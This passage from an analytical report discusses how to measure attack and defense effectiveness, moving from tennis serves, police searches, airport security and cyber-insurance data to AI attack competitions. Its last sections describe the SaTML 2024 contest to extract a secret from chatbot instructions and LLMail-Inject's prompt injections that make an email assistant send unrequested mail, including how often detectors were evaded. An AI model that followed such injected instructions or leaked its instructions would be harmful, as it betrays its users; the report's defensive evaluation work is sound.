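Gauriot and colleagues largely removed this problem by using ball-tracking records of 465,262 serves from 3,172 professional matches between 2005 and 2009. On first serves from the right side of the court, men won 65.0% of points when serving left and 64.7% when serving right. From the left side, they won 63.9% and 63.8%. Averages over many players could hide differences that cancel out, so they also tested whether the two win rates were equal for each server on each side of the court in each match. Of 7,198 such tests for men's first serves, 5.06% rejected equality at the 5% level, almost exactly the share expected by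 chance. They also simulated the illustrative game with every receiver guessing left 65% of the time instead of 66.7%, which makes the server's two win rates differ by less than one percentage point. Tests on a dataset of about this size would detect that mistake 85% of the time.

Serve directions with nearly equal win rates were not always used equally often. On second serves from the right side, men served left only 30% of the time, but won 52.5% of those points and 52.0% of the others.

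Women's results fitted the theory less well than men's. Gauriot and colleagues used an overall test with a random element, so they ran it 10,000 times on the same data. Women's first serves failed in 45% of runs, and men's in almost none. The difference came from lower-ranked receivers. When the receiver was ranked 17th in the world (the median) or better, women's results were consistent with equal win rates. Students playing a card game in a laboratory experiment failed the same test in every run, even though the data covered only 5,250 decisions.

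Professionals also switch sides too often to be unpredictable. The researchers estimate that a man who serves equally often to both sides will follow a serve to the right with another only 42% of the time, and a woman only 34%. A receiver who noticed this could exploit it.

In *Minimax Under Pressure*, Depoorter, Jantschgi and colleagues (2025) argue that the earlier tests combined situations that players treat differently. They studied ten of the best male servers of 2010–2015, split serves into three directions (wide, at the body and down the middle), and separated pressure points, such as break points, from the rest. John Isner's most successful serve from the left side of the court was the wide one, which he used on 38% of ordinary points and 51% of pressure points.

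For the ten players together, Depoorter and colleagues reject the standard theory with 99% confidence. When they leave pressure out of the analysis, the evidence against equal win rates mostly disappears. Their evidence that players change where they serve under pressure is more convincing than their evidence that win rates differ. Five of their 40 tests reject equal win rates at the 5% level, where chance would produce about two. Ten of their 60 tests reject the hypothesis that players keep the same mix of serves under pressure, where chance would produce about three.

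The change of aim may still be sensible. Depoorter and colleagues point out that a receiver who sees a serve too often learns to return it, so a server might do well to save the best serve for important points. The change may also partly reflect a selection effect, because the researchers pooled matches against different opponents, though they chose opponents of similar rank and style. Pressure points presumably come up more often against strong returners, and players may aim differently against such opponents whatever the score.

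### What hit rates reveal about police searches

*Racial Bias in Motor Vehicle Searches* (Knowles, Persico and Todd, 1999) applies similar reasoning to police who search cars for drugs. In its model, drivers consider the risk of a search when deciding whether to carry drugs, and police consider how likely a driver is to be carrying drugs when deciding whether to search. The hit rate is the share of searches that find drugs.

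Suppose a find is worth 1 to the police and a search costs them 0.3. They can tell two groups of drivers apart:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Driver's gain from carrying drugs without a search | 1 | 1 |
| Driver's loss if police search and find drugs | 4 | 9 |
| Search rate at which carrying breaks even | 20% | 10% |
| Share of drivers carrying drugs | 30% | 30% |

If more than 30% of group A carried drugs, every search would be worth making, so police would search the whole group and carrying would stop being worthwhile. If fewer than 30% did, police would search nobody in the group and everybody in it would carry. The only stable rate is therefore 30%. The same holds for group B, so the hit rates are equal even though police search group A twice as often.

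In this model, a group's hit rate depends only on how likely a find must be before police will search its members, not on how much the group gains from carrying drugs. If police disliked group A enough to search its members for a 20% chance of a find, the hit rate in that group would settle at 20%. Knowles and colleagues therefore proposed comparing hit rates as a test for prejudice.

Knowles and colleagues applied the test to 1,582 searches on Interstate 95 in Maryland between 1995 and 1999. Black drivers accounted for 63% of the searches but only about 18% of motorists on the road. The hit rates were 34% for Black drivers and 32% for white drivers, a difference that chance could easily explain. The rate for Hispanic drivers was 11%, though from only 97 searches. By the logic of the test, the police were prejudiced against Hispanic drivers but not against Black drivers. Persico and Todd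 (2004), in *Using Hit Rate Tests to Test for Racial Bias in Law Enforcement*, showed that the test still works if individual officers and drivers have different things to gain and lose, and found no sign of bias in searches in Wichita, Kansas.

The test works only if drivers in every group are indifferent between carrying drugs and not carrying them. Dharmapala and Ross (2003), in *Racial Bias in Motor Vehicle Searches*, a paper with the same main title, object that many potential offenders go unobserved by police. In the example above, police have to search 20% of group A to make carrying unprofitable. If they observe only 10% of the group, they can't reach that rate even by searching everyone they observe, so all of group A will carry drugs.

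Drivers who always carry drugs can distort the comparison. Suppose police find drugs in 32% of searches of both Black and white drivers, but one in ten of the Black drivers searched always carries drugs, while none of the white drivers does. The hit rate among the other Black drivers must then be about 24%. Police would be searching them despite a lower chance of finding drugs than with white drivers, which is prejudice by the model's definition, even though the overall hit rates are equal.

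Dharmapala and Ross reanalyzed the Maryland data under different assumptions about who always carries. Each assumption requires leaving out the finds that tell nothing about how police treat drivers who are on the fence:

| Who always carries | Searches left out | Hit rate for Black drivers compared with white drivers | What the model would conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | None | 3 points higher, not significant | No prejudice |
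| Drivers with felony amounts | Felony finds | 4 points lower, weak evidence | Prejudice against Black drivers |
| Drivers with smaller amounts | Lesser finds | 13 points higher, strong evidence | Prejudice against white drivers |

They couldn't determine which assumption was right, and another pattern in the data is evidence against all three. The hit rate was more than five percentage points lower between 6 a.m. and 4 p.m. than at other times. Police can take the time of day into account, so in the original model they would have shifted their searches until the gap closed.

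Feigenberg and Miller (2021), in *Would Eliminating Racial Disparities in Motor Vehicle Searches Have Efficiency Costs?*, avoided assuming an equilibrium. They used about five million speeding stops by Texas troopers from 2009 to 2015. They argue that which trooper makes a stop at a given place and time is close to random, so troopers with different search habits face similar drivers. Some troopers almost never searched anyone, while others searched more than 3% of the drivers they stopped.

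Texas troopers who searched twice as often found contraband about twice as often, so the extra drivers they searched were about as likely to be carrying it as the rest. The hit rate was therefore about the same as the odds for the least suspicious drivers police searched. It could have been much higher, because a hit rate is an average over everyone searched.

Troopers searched 2.2% of Black drivers, 1.2% of Hispanic drivers and 0.8% of white drivers, and found contraband in 33%, 25% and 37% of those searches, respectively. Feigenberg and Miller conclude that troopers could find more contraband with the same number of searches if they searched all three groups at the same rate. That prediction holds only if drivers don't change their behavior much in response.

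There is some evidence that more searches wouldn't deter drivers from carrying contraband. In 2014, Texas sent many more troopers to the Mexican border in a well-publicized operation. Searches rose sharply, but the hit rate hardly changed. In the model of Knowles and colleagues, a search rate above the break-even level should stop people from carrying drugs, and the hit rate should collapse. Feigenberg and Miller call the evidence only suggestive, but they consider the lack of deterrence inconsistent with the model. The kind of offense may be part of the explanation. About 45% of the contraband was in a category that includes drug paraphernalia and open containers of alcohol, and someone with an open container in the car may never have thought about the odds of a search.

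A hit rate measures how often police searches succeed. Inferring from it how many people would offend without searches, or how well searches deter them, requires separate evidence on how those people respond to searches.

### Metal detectors and terrorism

US airports began installing metal detectors in January 1973, and hijackings fell sharply, as William Landes reported in 1978. According to the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, the economists Walter Enders and Todd Sandler made one of their first discoveries while analyzing Landes's study. They expected terrorist groups to behave somewhat like businesses, switching to similar kinds of attack when one kind became harder to carry out.

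Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, tested this with quarterly counts of several types of international attack from 1968 to 1988. In their model, the number of each type depended on recent numbers of the other types, and they estimated how much each count shifted when a new policy began. Metal detectors reduced hijackings and incidents involving diplomats, but kidnappings, assassinations and hostage sieges increased. Fortifying US embassies reduced sieges in the long run but increased assassinations.

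A count of hijackings alone would therefore overstate the benefit of metal detectors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that hijackings fall from 30 a year to 10, while other hostage-takings rise from 20 to 32 because hijackers switch to them. The detectors appear to have prevented 20 attacks if only hijackings are counted, but the total has fallen by only 8. If a hijacking kills one person on average and another hostage-taking kills two, annual deaths rise from 70 to 74. In general, a measure does more harm than good if the fraction of deterred attacks that are replaced by other attacks, multiplied by the harm of a replacement relative to the original, exceeds one. Here 12 of the 20 deterred hijackings are replaced, so the product is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2.

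Attackers may switch to more harmful kinds of attack. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler (2023), in *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies*, report that terrorists mainly switched to kidnappings, which caused more casualties than hijackings in the 1970s. After the US strengthened its embassies, attackers more often went after diplomats outside them. According to the US National Science Foundation (NSF), Sandler concluded that this may have meant fewer recorded incidents but more harm to people.

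It is much less certain how much of the fall in hijackings was displacement. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler show that other hostage-takings rose greatly in the three years after January 1973, but the timing alone doesn't prove that would-be hijackers were responsible. Metal detectors were also only one of the changes. Landes reports in *An Economic Study of US Aircraft Hijacking* that the authorities caught every offender from 1973 to 1976, and that sentences from 1972 to 1974 averaged almost 30 years. Some people may have given up hijacking because of the punishment, regardless of the detectors.

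Many hijackers also had no obvious substitute for hijacking. *Testing a rational choice model of airline hijackings* (Dugan, LaFree and Piquero, 2005) examined 1,101 attempted hijackings worldwide from 1931 to 2003. New attempts became less likely after airports introduced metal detectors and put law enforcement at passenger checkpoints. Fewer people tried to divert planes to Cuba once Cuba made hijacking a crime. But the policies significantly reduced only hijackings unrelated to terrorism. Much of the deterrence probably didn't lead to other attacks, because someone who wanted to get to Cuba would have gained nothing by kidnapping an ambassador.

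This is hard to reconcile with the idea that terrorists simply moved from planes to other targets, because few can have switched if they hijacked about as many planes as before. However, the lack of a significant effect doesn't prove there was none, and the studies may also define terrorism differently. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler count forcing a US domestic flight to Cuba to seek asylum as international terrorism. Displacement was probably partial, and it differed between types of hijacker. If Dugan and colleagues are right, terrorists also made up a larger share of the remaining hijackers, so a change in the outcome of the average hijacking could have come from a change in who was hijacking planes as well as from airport security.

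Reviews of the research are similarly cautious. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime policies, describes a review of five studies in which tighter airport security reduced hijackings by about six per unit of time. Public Safety Canada, a government department, reports that metal detectors reduce hijackings but may lead terrorists to switch to other attacks. It also notes that there are almost no high-quality evaluations of counterterrorism.

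Bandyopadhyay and Sandler report that hijackings rose again between 1978 and 1981, after hijackers found ways around the detectors. Some smuggled plastic guns on board, and others threatened to set fire to bottles of liquid that they said was flammable. An evaluation that ended in 1976 would have missed the increase.

### Experience, feedback and knowledge of the defense

Experience seems to help people choose well, but mostly in the task where they gained it. Professional tennis players play much closer to what the theory predicts than students do in laboratory games. Gauriot and colleagues note that researchers failed to replicate a finding that professional soccer players play laboratory games optimally, and that expert chess players played one such game much like typical students. A skilled programmer who has never attacked a chatbot may therefore choose targets and methods badly at first.

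Feedback varies even more. A tennis server learns the result of each point within seconds and faces the same receiver dozens of times in an afternoon. Texas troopers search about 1% of the drivers they stop for speeding, so most drivers learn almost nothing about the odds of a search. Someone trying to jailbreak a public chatbot is closer to the tennis player, because each attempt gets an immediate answer and takes little effort. Feedback is much poorer if the developer closes the account a week later, since the attacker may not know which attempt was responsible.

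Attackers also have to know about a defense before it can deter them. Airport metal detectors are easy to see, and hijackers eventually adapted to them. Highway search rates are much harder to observe. If a company installs a filter without announcing it, everyone who would have attacked without the filter will still attack at first. The early attack success rate therefore measures the filter's strength better than the rate after weak attackers have learned to stay away.

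## Evidence from company security surveys

In surveys, companies that take more security precautions often report more cyber incidents than companies that take fewer. Taken at face value, this suggests that security is useless or even harmful. A study of Israeli companies changed which firms it compared and found the opposite, but its estimate is imprecise and relies on an assumption that is hard to check.

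### Threat, exposure and security

*SoK* (Woods and Böhme, 2021) reviewed the research on cyber losses and proposed a causal model to interpret it. *More Security, less Harm?* (von Skarczinski, Dreissigacker and Teuteberg, 2022) explains that, in this model, harm can't occur without a threat, meaning an attacker. Security reduces the threat's effect, while exposure amplifies it because a firm with more ways in and more worth stealing has more to defend.

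Suppose a bank faces 200 serious attacks a year and stops 95% of them, while a bakery faces 4 and stops half. The bank has 10 incidents and the bakery has 2. Anyone who compared only the incident counts would conclude that the bakery had the better defense.

Researchers can't observe threat, exposure or security directly, so they rely on indicators, such as how quickly a firm installs updates. Threat is especially hard to measure. When von Skarczinski and colleagues applied the model to a survey of 5,000 German firms, they had no separate measure of threat and assumed that the firms' characteristics would reflect it. They also analyzed only 493 firms, all of which had lost money in an incident. Such a sample may show how security limits the damage from a successful attack, but it leaves out every attack that security stopped.

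Woods and Böhme show that simple comparisons can link higher security spending, or installing updates, to more break-ins. Once studies account for threat and exposure, security helps explain who gets compromised. Exposure still explains more of the variation than preventive security does, according to a summary of Böhme's seminar *Quantifying Cyber Risk* (2021).

*Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2024), a review of 18 studies, reports the results of a study of web-hosting companies by Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues (2017). The numbers of internet addresses and domains that a company managed explained 71% of the variation in abuse on its network. Adding dozens of security indicators explained another 3%. Good security could still prevent much of the abuse. If some companies host a thousand times as many sites as others, size will account for most of the variation even if good security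 halves the abuse at every company that has it.

### Why better-protected companies report more incidents

Attractive targets tend to buy more security. In this invented example, strong security reduces incidents among both attractive targets and other firms:

| | Attractive targets | Other firms | All firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms with strong security | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Share of them with an incident | 40% | 5% | 33% |
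| Firms with weak security | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Share of them with an incident | 60% | 10% | 20% |

Overall, the firms with strong security have more incidents, because most of them are attractive targets. As a real example, *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* notes that financial firms suffer many attacks despite investing in the best controls.

Firms also buy security after a breach. Suppose 30 of 100 unprotected firms have a breach, and 20 of those then install a product that does nothing. Ten of the other 70 install it too. A survey at the end of the year would show that 67% of the firms with the product had a breach, compared with 14% of those without it. The survey would need to record when each firm bought the product to show that the breaches came first.

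Research on US hospitals shows how much the timing of security investment can matter. A later version of the Israeli study, *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents* (Gandal, Moore and colleagues, 2022), summarizes two hospital studies. Angst and colleagues (2017) found that hospitals that invested more in security had more breaches. Kwon and Johnson (2014) separated investments made before a breach from those made after one, and found that hospitals that had invested beforehand were less likely to have a later breach.

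Better-equipped firms detect a larger share of their break-ins. A firm with good monitoring that has 20 break-ins and detects 90% of them will report 18, while a firm with poor monitoring that has 40 and detects 25% will report 10. The same problem affects records of AI misuse.

Adjusting for size and industry can correct for some of the difference in how attractive companies are to attackers, and purchase dates can correct for timing. Neither corrects for differences in detection. That requires evidence of breaches that doesn't depend on the victim noticing them.

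### The Israeli survey

In 2020 and 2021, Israel's statistics bureau and its National Cyber Directorate surveyed private businesses with more than ten employees. The survey excluded finance, health, education and agriculture. Firms were required to answer, and 2,020 of the 2,500 that received the survey did.

The survey asked firms which of 20 security controls they used and whether they had handled a cyberattack in the previous 12 months. It also asked whether they knew of the directorate's June 2017 guidance, which is more than 140 pages long, and whether they had implemented it. Gandal and colleagues studied the 993 firms that knew of the guidance. On average, these firms used 15 of the 20 controls, and 46% had handled an attack.

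Firms with more security controls were still more likely to have an incident after adjusting for revenue, size, industry and internet use. Each additional control went with a 2.3-percentage-point higher chance of an incident. Firms with all six basic controls were 9.5 points more likely to report an incident than similar firms without the full set. Those controls were a strong password policy, up-to-date systems, two-factor login, malware detection, software that the manufacturer still supports, and encryption.

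Gandal and colleagues then used an instrumental variable, which affects how much security a firm has but is otherwise unrelated to its incidents. For example, a government might mail vouchers for security software to randomly chosen firms. Firms that choose to install the software may be unusual, but random assignment makes the firms with vouchers comparable to those without. If 60% of the firms with vouchers install the software and 26% have an incident, compared with 40% and 30% of the other firms, then the vouchers raised installation by 20 points and reduced incidents by 4. The software must therefore reduce the chance of an incident by 4/0.20 = 20 points among the firms that installed it because of the voucher.

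In the Israeli study, full implementation of the guidance plays the part of the voucher. The 384 firms that reported it had about 1.24 more controls than similar firms that had implemented the guidance partly or not at all. The published estimates imply that they were also about 5.8 points less likely to have had an incident. Dividing one by the other gives the corrected estimate:

$$\frac{-5.8}{1.24} \approx -4.7 \text{ percentage points per control}$$

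By the same method, having all six basic controls lowers the estimated chance of an incident by 38 percentage points, from 80% to 42%, for large, high-revenue firms that sell online and use cloud services. Going from 13 controls to 18 lowers it from 81% to 58%.

These estimates are very imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the six basic controls runs from an 81-point reduction to a 5-point increase. Gandal and colleagues call the results statistically significant, but the two-sided p-value is 0.09. The results meet the usual 5% standard only in a one-sided test, which tests only whether security reduces incidents.

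The 38-point figure is also probably too high. It is the same 5.8-point difference divided by the 15-point difference in the share of firms with all six controls. This calculation attributes the entire benefit to those six controls, but firms that implemented the guidance may have added others too. Firms with all six had 18 controls on average and the others had 13, so the per-control estimate suggests a reduction of about 23 points for the whole package.

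It is also unclear what kind of incident became rarer. In the 2022 version, Gandal and colleagues assumed that "handling" an attack meant the attack had succeeded. In the later version, they explain that the survey also counted failed attempts. Only about a tenth of the firms that had handled an incident reported any harm. The fall from 80% to 42% therefore covers both attempts and breaches, and the number of successful breaches may have changed by more or less.

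### Were the firms that followed the directive different?

Firms were not randomly assigned to implement the guidance. Gandal and colleagues interpret full implementation as a sign that a firm is vigilant, and argue that otherwise similar firms may differ in vigilance. Firms that fully implemented the guidance were similar to the others in most respects: 24% were in high tech, against 25% of the others, and 20% of each group sold online. But 35% of the implementing firms were in manufacturing, against 42% of the others, and 41% were international, against 47%. The regressions adjust for high-risk industries, including manufacturing, but not for whether a firm is international.

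A more serious problem is that vigilance probably prevents incidents in ways a count of controls doesn't capture. Two firms can both truthfully say they keep their systems up to date, while one installs urgent fixes within a day and the other takes three weeks. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* concludes that how a firm implements a control seems to matter more than whether it has the control. If vigilance accounts for half of the 5.8-point difference, the true effect per control is half the published estimate, and if it accounts for the whole difference, the number of controls has no effect.

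Gandal and colleagues consider their estimate conservative because some firms may have followed the guidance in response to an incident, which would make following it look less useful than it is. Better detection by vigilant firms would have the same effect. But general carefulness would make the guidance look more useful, and the data aren't enough to determine which bias is larger.

A simpler comparison in the paper has the same ambiguity. Among firms with all six basic controls, 47% of those that had implemented the guidance reported an incident, against 65% of those that hadn't. Among firms without the full set, the figures were 38% and 41%. Gandal and colleagues infer that the implementing firms had more often installed their controls before an attack. The figures are consistent with that, but also with vigilant firms using the same controls better. Even among the implementing firms,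 those with all six controls were more likely to report an incident than those without the full set, 47% against 38%.

The study makes a reasonable case that the raw association is misleading and that better security, broadly understood, reduces incidents. It provides much weaker evidence of how many incidents a particular control would prevent.

### Security controls and insurance claims

Few of the studies in the 2024 review could establish cause and effect, and none was a randomized trial. The review therefore identified controls that repeatedly ranked near the top. Reducing the attack surface (the parts of a network that outsiders can reach) came first, and installing security updates quickly came second. In a study by the insurance broker Marsh, firms that hardened their systems, for example by switching off unneeded features, were 5.58 times less likely to make a claim.

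Estimates of how well multi-factor authentication works, which requires a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone, vary widely. In a study of Microsoft accounts, it reduced the risk of compromise by 99%. In Marsh's study of whole organizations, it had the weakest association with fewer claims of the 11 controls tested. Some firms may not have applied it everywhere, and Marsh's clients may face more capable attackers. *Effectiveness of Security Controls* (Seymour and Woods, 2024), a presentation to US insurance regulators, cites Google data in which multi-factor authentication stopped every automated attempt to take over an account, but codes sent by text message stopped only 76% of targeted attacks. The measured effectiveness of a control can therefore depend heavily on the mix of attackers.

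A security control can also be a sign of a well-run firm. The review cites a study in which 69% of ransomware victims with multi-factor authentication paid the ransom, against 81% of those without it. Multi-factor authentication can't restore encrypted files, so the firms that used it were probably better prepared in other ways. In *Incident response planning linked to fewer cyber insurance claims*, Recamara reports a more recent Marsh finding that firms that rehearsed their response to an attack were 13% less likely to have a serious incident. Rehearsing may also be a sign of a well-run firm.

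The largest differences in claims involve particular products. Firms with an internet-exposed Cisco ASA device, which provides remote access to a company network, were 4.7 times more likely to make a claim, according to data from the insurer Coalition, where Seymour works. Seymour and Woods ask whether such products are less secure or attackers concentrate on them because they are popular. They also point out that insurers act on what they find. If an insurer refuses risky users of a product or makes them add protection, the remaining users will have fewer claims, and the product will look safer than it is.

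At-Bay, another insurer, draws conclusions about security products from how often its clients had them when a claim occurred. This works only if that rate is compared with the product's use among all clients. When 40% of the firms that make claims use a product, that is a bad sign if 20% of all clients use it and a good sign if 80% do.

Claims can also become more frequent while losses fall. At Coalition, claims per policyholder rose by 3% in 2025, while the average loss fell by 19%, according to Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Claims Frequency Rises but Severity Falls as Businesses Improve Defensive Posture* (2026). Together, these changes imply a drop of about 17% in the cost per policyholder. Coalition credits better security and faster responses, but changes in its clients or in the attackers' methods could have contributed.

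### Which software flaws attackers use

Attackers also choose among the flaws in the software that companies run. Loupia (2026) reports in *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025* that security organizations had recorded more than 100,000 new flaws in 2026 by mid-November, more than twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck says that researchers found most of the new flaws with the help of AI. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, VulnCheck also finds that attackers exploit only about 1.4% of flaws, a share that has remained stable.

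A stable share of flaws being exploited isn't reassuring when the total number of flaws is growing. If 1.4% applies to both years, the number exploited has risen from about 670 to 1,400. Google's researchers use a much narrower count, which has also risen, from 127 exploited flaws in all of 2025 to 141 in the first eight months of 2026, as Greig (2026) reports in *Google*.

The share of published flaws that attackers exploit is hard to interpret. The operators of Zero Day Clock, a website that tracks published and exploited flaws, refuse to calculate it because more organizations can now register flaws, which increases the number published but not the number exploited. Recent flaws have also had less time to attract attackers. Older research in the 2024 review found that attackers eventually exploit about 5% of flaws. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault,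 2026) reports that VulnCheck found a share of only about 1% for flaws discovered with AI, perhaps partly because attackers have had less time to exploit them.

A count of recorded flaws mainly reflects how hard people are looking and how much repair work is needed. The flaws were in the software before anyone recorded them, and finding them makes the software safer if the developers fix them before attackers can use them. The 1.4% figure is a share of flaws rather than attempts, so it is not an attack success rate. A single flaw in a popular product may let attackers into thousands of companies.

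Treating all flaws as equally likely targets can make a defense look much better than it is. A 2019 study by Such and colleagues tested Cyber Essentials, a British set of basic security controls, against a random sample of 200 flaws. Of the 137 that could have affected the study's four hypothetical companies, the controls fully or partly protected against 135 (98.5%). An attacker who can find and use either of the other two can still get past the controls.

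A company can reduce its immediate risk more by fixing the few flaws that attackers are using than by fixing many more chosen at random. But a flaw that nobody has exploited may still be dangerous, because attackers may have ignored it only because easier ones were available.

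## AI attack competitions in which participants choose their targets

AI attack competitions record failed attempts as well as successful ones, which insurance claims and company surveys rarely do. The competitions also record who made each attempt and which defense it targeted. But participants still choose their targets to win prize money and a place on the leaderboard, so the scoring rules can affect the attack success rate (ASR) as much as the defenses do.

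### SaTML 2024 and the effect of scoring rules

*Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024) describes an early competition of this kind, held by SaTML, an academic conference on secure machine learning. Defending teams received a chatbot whose instructions contained a secret six-character string, and added their own instructions and filters to keep the chatbot from revealing it. The organizers accepted 44 of the 72 defenses after checking that the chatbots were still useful. Attackers held 137,063 chats with the accepted chatbots and extracted the secret in 5,461 of them (4%), including at least one chat against each defense.

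The 4% figure greatly understates how often a team succeeded against a defense. The 65 attacking teams and 44 defenses make 2,860 possible pairings, of which 1,186 occurred. The team extracted the secret at least once in 610 of those (51%), and the average pairing involved about 116 chats. Nobody knows how the teams would have done in the 1,674 pairings they skipped.

The scoring rules gave them reasons to skip. A team that extracted a secret earned 1,050 points, minus 50 for each scored chat it had held with that defense. The first three teams to break a defense also got a bonus of 200, 100 or 50 points. The organizers then multiplied the total by the value of the defense, which started at 1 and fell by 15% each time a team broke it:

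$$\text{score} = (1050 - 50c + b) \times 0.85^{n}$$

Here $c$ is the number of scored chats, $b$ is the bonus and $n$ is the number of teams that have broken the defense, including this one.

Suppose a team expects to need five chats. If it is the first to break a defense and no other team breaks it later, it earns (800 + 200) × 0.85 = 850 points. If ten teams have already broken the defense, it earns 800 × 0.85¹¹, or about 134 points. A team with time for only one target should choose the unbroken defense unless it is less than 16% as likely to break that one as the other.

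These incentives can affect who attacks a defense and how, and therefore its ASR. Unbroken defenses may attract the best teams, which raises their ASRs, or wild experiments, which lower them. The deduction of 50 points per chat applied only to scored chats, and teams could practice without losing points on copies of the defenses that held different secrets. The 4% figure combines practice and scored chats, so a team might contribute 200 practice failures before extracting the real secret on its first scored try.

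The organizers ranked defenses by how many teams broke them, which avoids these problems with the ASR. A defense could still rank well because few teams attacked it. The falling values made this less likely, because a neglected defense kept its full value while the others became worth less.

### LLMail-Inject and the team success rate

Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *LLMail-Inject*, dealt with uneven effort more directly. Participants in their competition sent emails to a simulated AI email assistant, and succeeded if the assistant then sent an email its user hadn't asked for. In the first phase, from December 2024 to February 2025, 292 teams made 370,724 submissions. They could choose among 40 "sub-levels", each of which combined one of two language models, one of four ways to select the emails the assistant would read, and one of five defenses:

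- a text classifier that Microsoft uses to recognize prompt injections;
- TaskTracker, which looks at a model's internal activity for signs that an email has changed its task;
- an LLM judge, meaning a language model that the organizers asked whether an email contained an injection;
- spotlighting, which marks the text of emails as data so that the assistant is less likely to follow instructions in it;
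- all of these together.

Fewer than 1% of submissions succeeded. As in the SaTML competition, a sub-level's value fell by 15% each time another team solved it, but failed submissions carried no penalty.

Abdelnabi and colleagues warn that the attack success rate (ASR) depends partly on where teams chose to spend their effort. Teams often worked on one sub-level for a long time, then used what they had learned on others. If a team fails 499 times at sub-level A, succeeds on the 500th try, and then breaks sub-level B on the first try with the same email, its ASR is 0.2% at A and 100% at B, even if the two defenses are equally strong.

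They therefore used the team success rate (TSR), which counts each team once per target:

$$\text{TSR} = \frac{\text{teams that eventually broke the target}}{\text{teams that attempted it}}$$

In the example, the team counts as a success at both A and B. The researchers report these rates for GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, at the fourth level, where the attacker also had to get the assistant to pass on a figure from another email:

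| Defense | TSR |
|---|---|
| Text classifier | 0.600 |
| Spotlighting | 0.529 |
| TaskTracker | 0.440 |
| LLM judge | 0.318 |
| All combined | 0.166 |

Small differences in the table may be due to chance. A rate of 0.529 could be 9 teams out of 17, and 0.318 could be 7 out of 22. With numbers that small, different results from two teams could change the order in the middle of the table.

The TSR corrects for uneven persistence, but it leaves out teams that never tried. In the earlier deterrence example, each attacker made one attempt, so if each counts as a team, the TSR equals the ASR and the strong defense still looks worse, at 30% against 13%. If weaker teams stayed away from the combined defenses, 0.166 overestimates the share of all teams that would have succeeded against them. Abdelnabi and colleagues partly addressed this by repeating the analysis with only the teams that had solved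 several sub-levels, and the ranking of the defenses stayed similar.

Two defenses with the same TSR can take different amounts of work to break. Teams that eventually succeeded made an average of 89 submissions before their first success against the text classifier, 159 against TaskTracker and 506 against the LLM judge. The standard deviations are even larger, at 426, 519 and 948, so a few very persistent teams probably raised these averages a lot.

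These averages leave out teams that gave up, which can hide most of the difference between two defenses. Suppose every team quits after 100 failed attempts. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 63% of teams will succeed, after 41 failures on average. If the chance is 0.1%, only 10% of teams will succeed, after 49 failures on average. The second defense is ten times as hard to break, but its average is only slightly higher. The LLM judge had both the lowest TSR of the three detectors and the highest number of attempts, so it was almost certainly the hardest for these teams to beat.

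The comparison between levels is less clear. Teams attacking GPT-4o-mini had their lowest TSR at the first level, where the assistant read only two emails. Successful teams also needed 157 attempts on average to get past the text classifier there, compared with about 50 at each of the other levels. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest that longer inputs make the model easier to attack. But many teams may have started at the first level, made their beginners' mistakes there, and reached the other levels with emails that already worked. If so, the first level's TSR would be low partly because the least committed teams tried it and went no further.

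### Attacks that evade detection are often weaker

The competition ran every email through the assistant, even those a defense had flagged, so the records include what the flagged emails would have done. In the first phase, 7,200 of the about 180,000 undetected emails (4%) made the assistant send an email, compared with 34,000 of the 183,000 detected emails (19%).

Estimating risk from a detector's miss rate can mislead when undetected emails are less potent than detected ones. If the two had been equally potent here, the undetected emails would have caused about 33,000 unwanted emails, more than four times the real number. Multiplying an average threat by an average vulnerability leads to the same error when the two are correlated.

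Abdelnabi and colleagues interpret the gap as a trade-off in which an email written to look harmless is less likely to control the assistant. That is plausible, but other factors probably widened the gap. The sub-levels with spotlighting had no detector, so every email sent to them counts as undetected, and spotlighting makes the assistant less likely to act. Some participants also sent emails just to see how a defense would respond.

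### Replaying the attacks against each detector

Replay means running one fixed set of recorded attacks against several defenses, which takes the choice of target away from the attackers. After the competition, Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed every attack that had made the assistant send an email, including those that a defense had caught. There were 25,323 from the first phase and 3,688 from the second, which ran in March and April 2025 with updated defenses. The table gives the share that each detector caught:

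| Detector | First-phase attacks | Second-phase attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier, original version | 0.604 | 0.425 |
| Text classifier, updated version | 0.678 | 0.487 |
| TaskTracker with the Phi-3 model | 0.761 | 0.896 |
| TaskTracker with the Phi-4 model | 0.881 | 0.998 |
| LLM judge | 0.994 | 0.965 |

The original text classifier was the same program in both columns, so its detection rate fell from 0.604 to 0.425 only because the attacks had changed. In the second phase, the organizers blocked emails that resembled earlier successes, so participants had to find new approaches. A company that saw a similar drop could mistake it for a fault in the classifier.

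The later attacks weren't harder for every detector, since TaskTracker caught more of them than of the earlier ones. The ranking of the detectors therefore depends on which attacks one replays. On first-phase attacks, the LLM judge did best, followed by TaskTracker and then the text classifier, the same order as by TSR. On second-phase attacks, TaskTracker with Phi-4 did better than the judge, and the text classifier again came last.

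Even that result needs qualifying, because a detector can catch more attacks simply by flagging more emails. Abdelnabi and colleagues ran the detectors, at their competition settings, on 1,000 genuine emails from the defunct energy company Enron. The text classifier flagged none, TaskTracker flagged 4.0% or 5.7% depending on the model, and the LLM judge flagged 5.0%. All the detectors combined flagged 10%, which the researchers consider too high for real use. The classifier might have caught more attacks if they had set it to flag as many genuine emails as the others did.

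In the second phase, no team broke GPT-4o-mini with all the defenses combined. But the organizers had changed at least six things at once and received only 90,916 submissions across all sub-levels, so it is impossible to tell which change was responsible or how much the lower effort contributed.

Abdelnabi and colleagues also replayed attacks against models that weren't in the competition. These succeeded 58% of the time on GPT-4o, 47% on GPT-5 mini and 22.8% on GPT-5. They succeeded 32% of the time on SecAlign, a model that Meta trained specifically to resist prompt injection. On earlier benchmarks, which used small sets of attack templates, attacks on SecAlign had succeeded less than 5% of the time.

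### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

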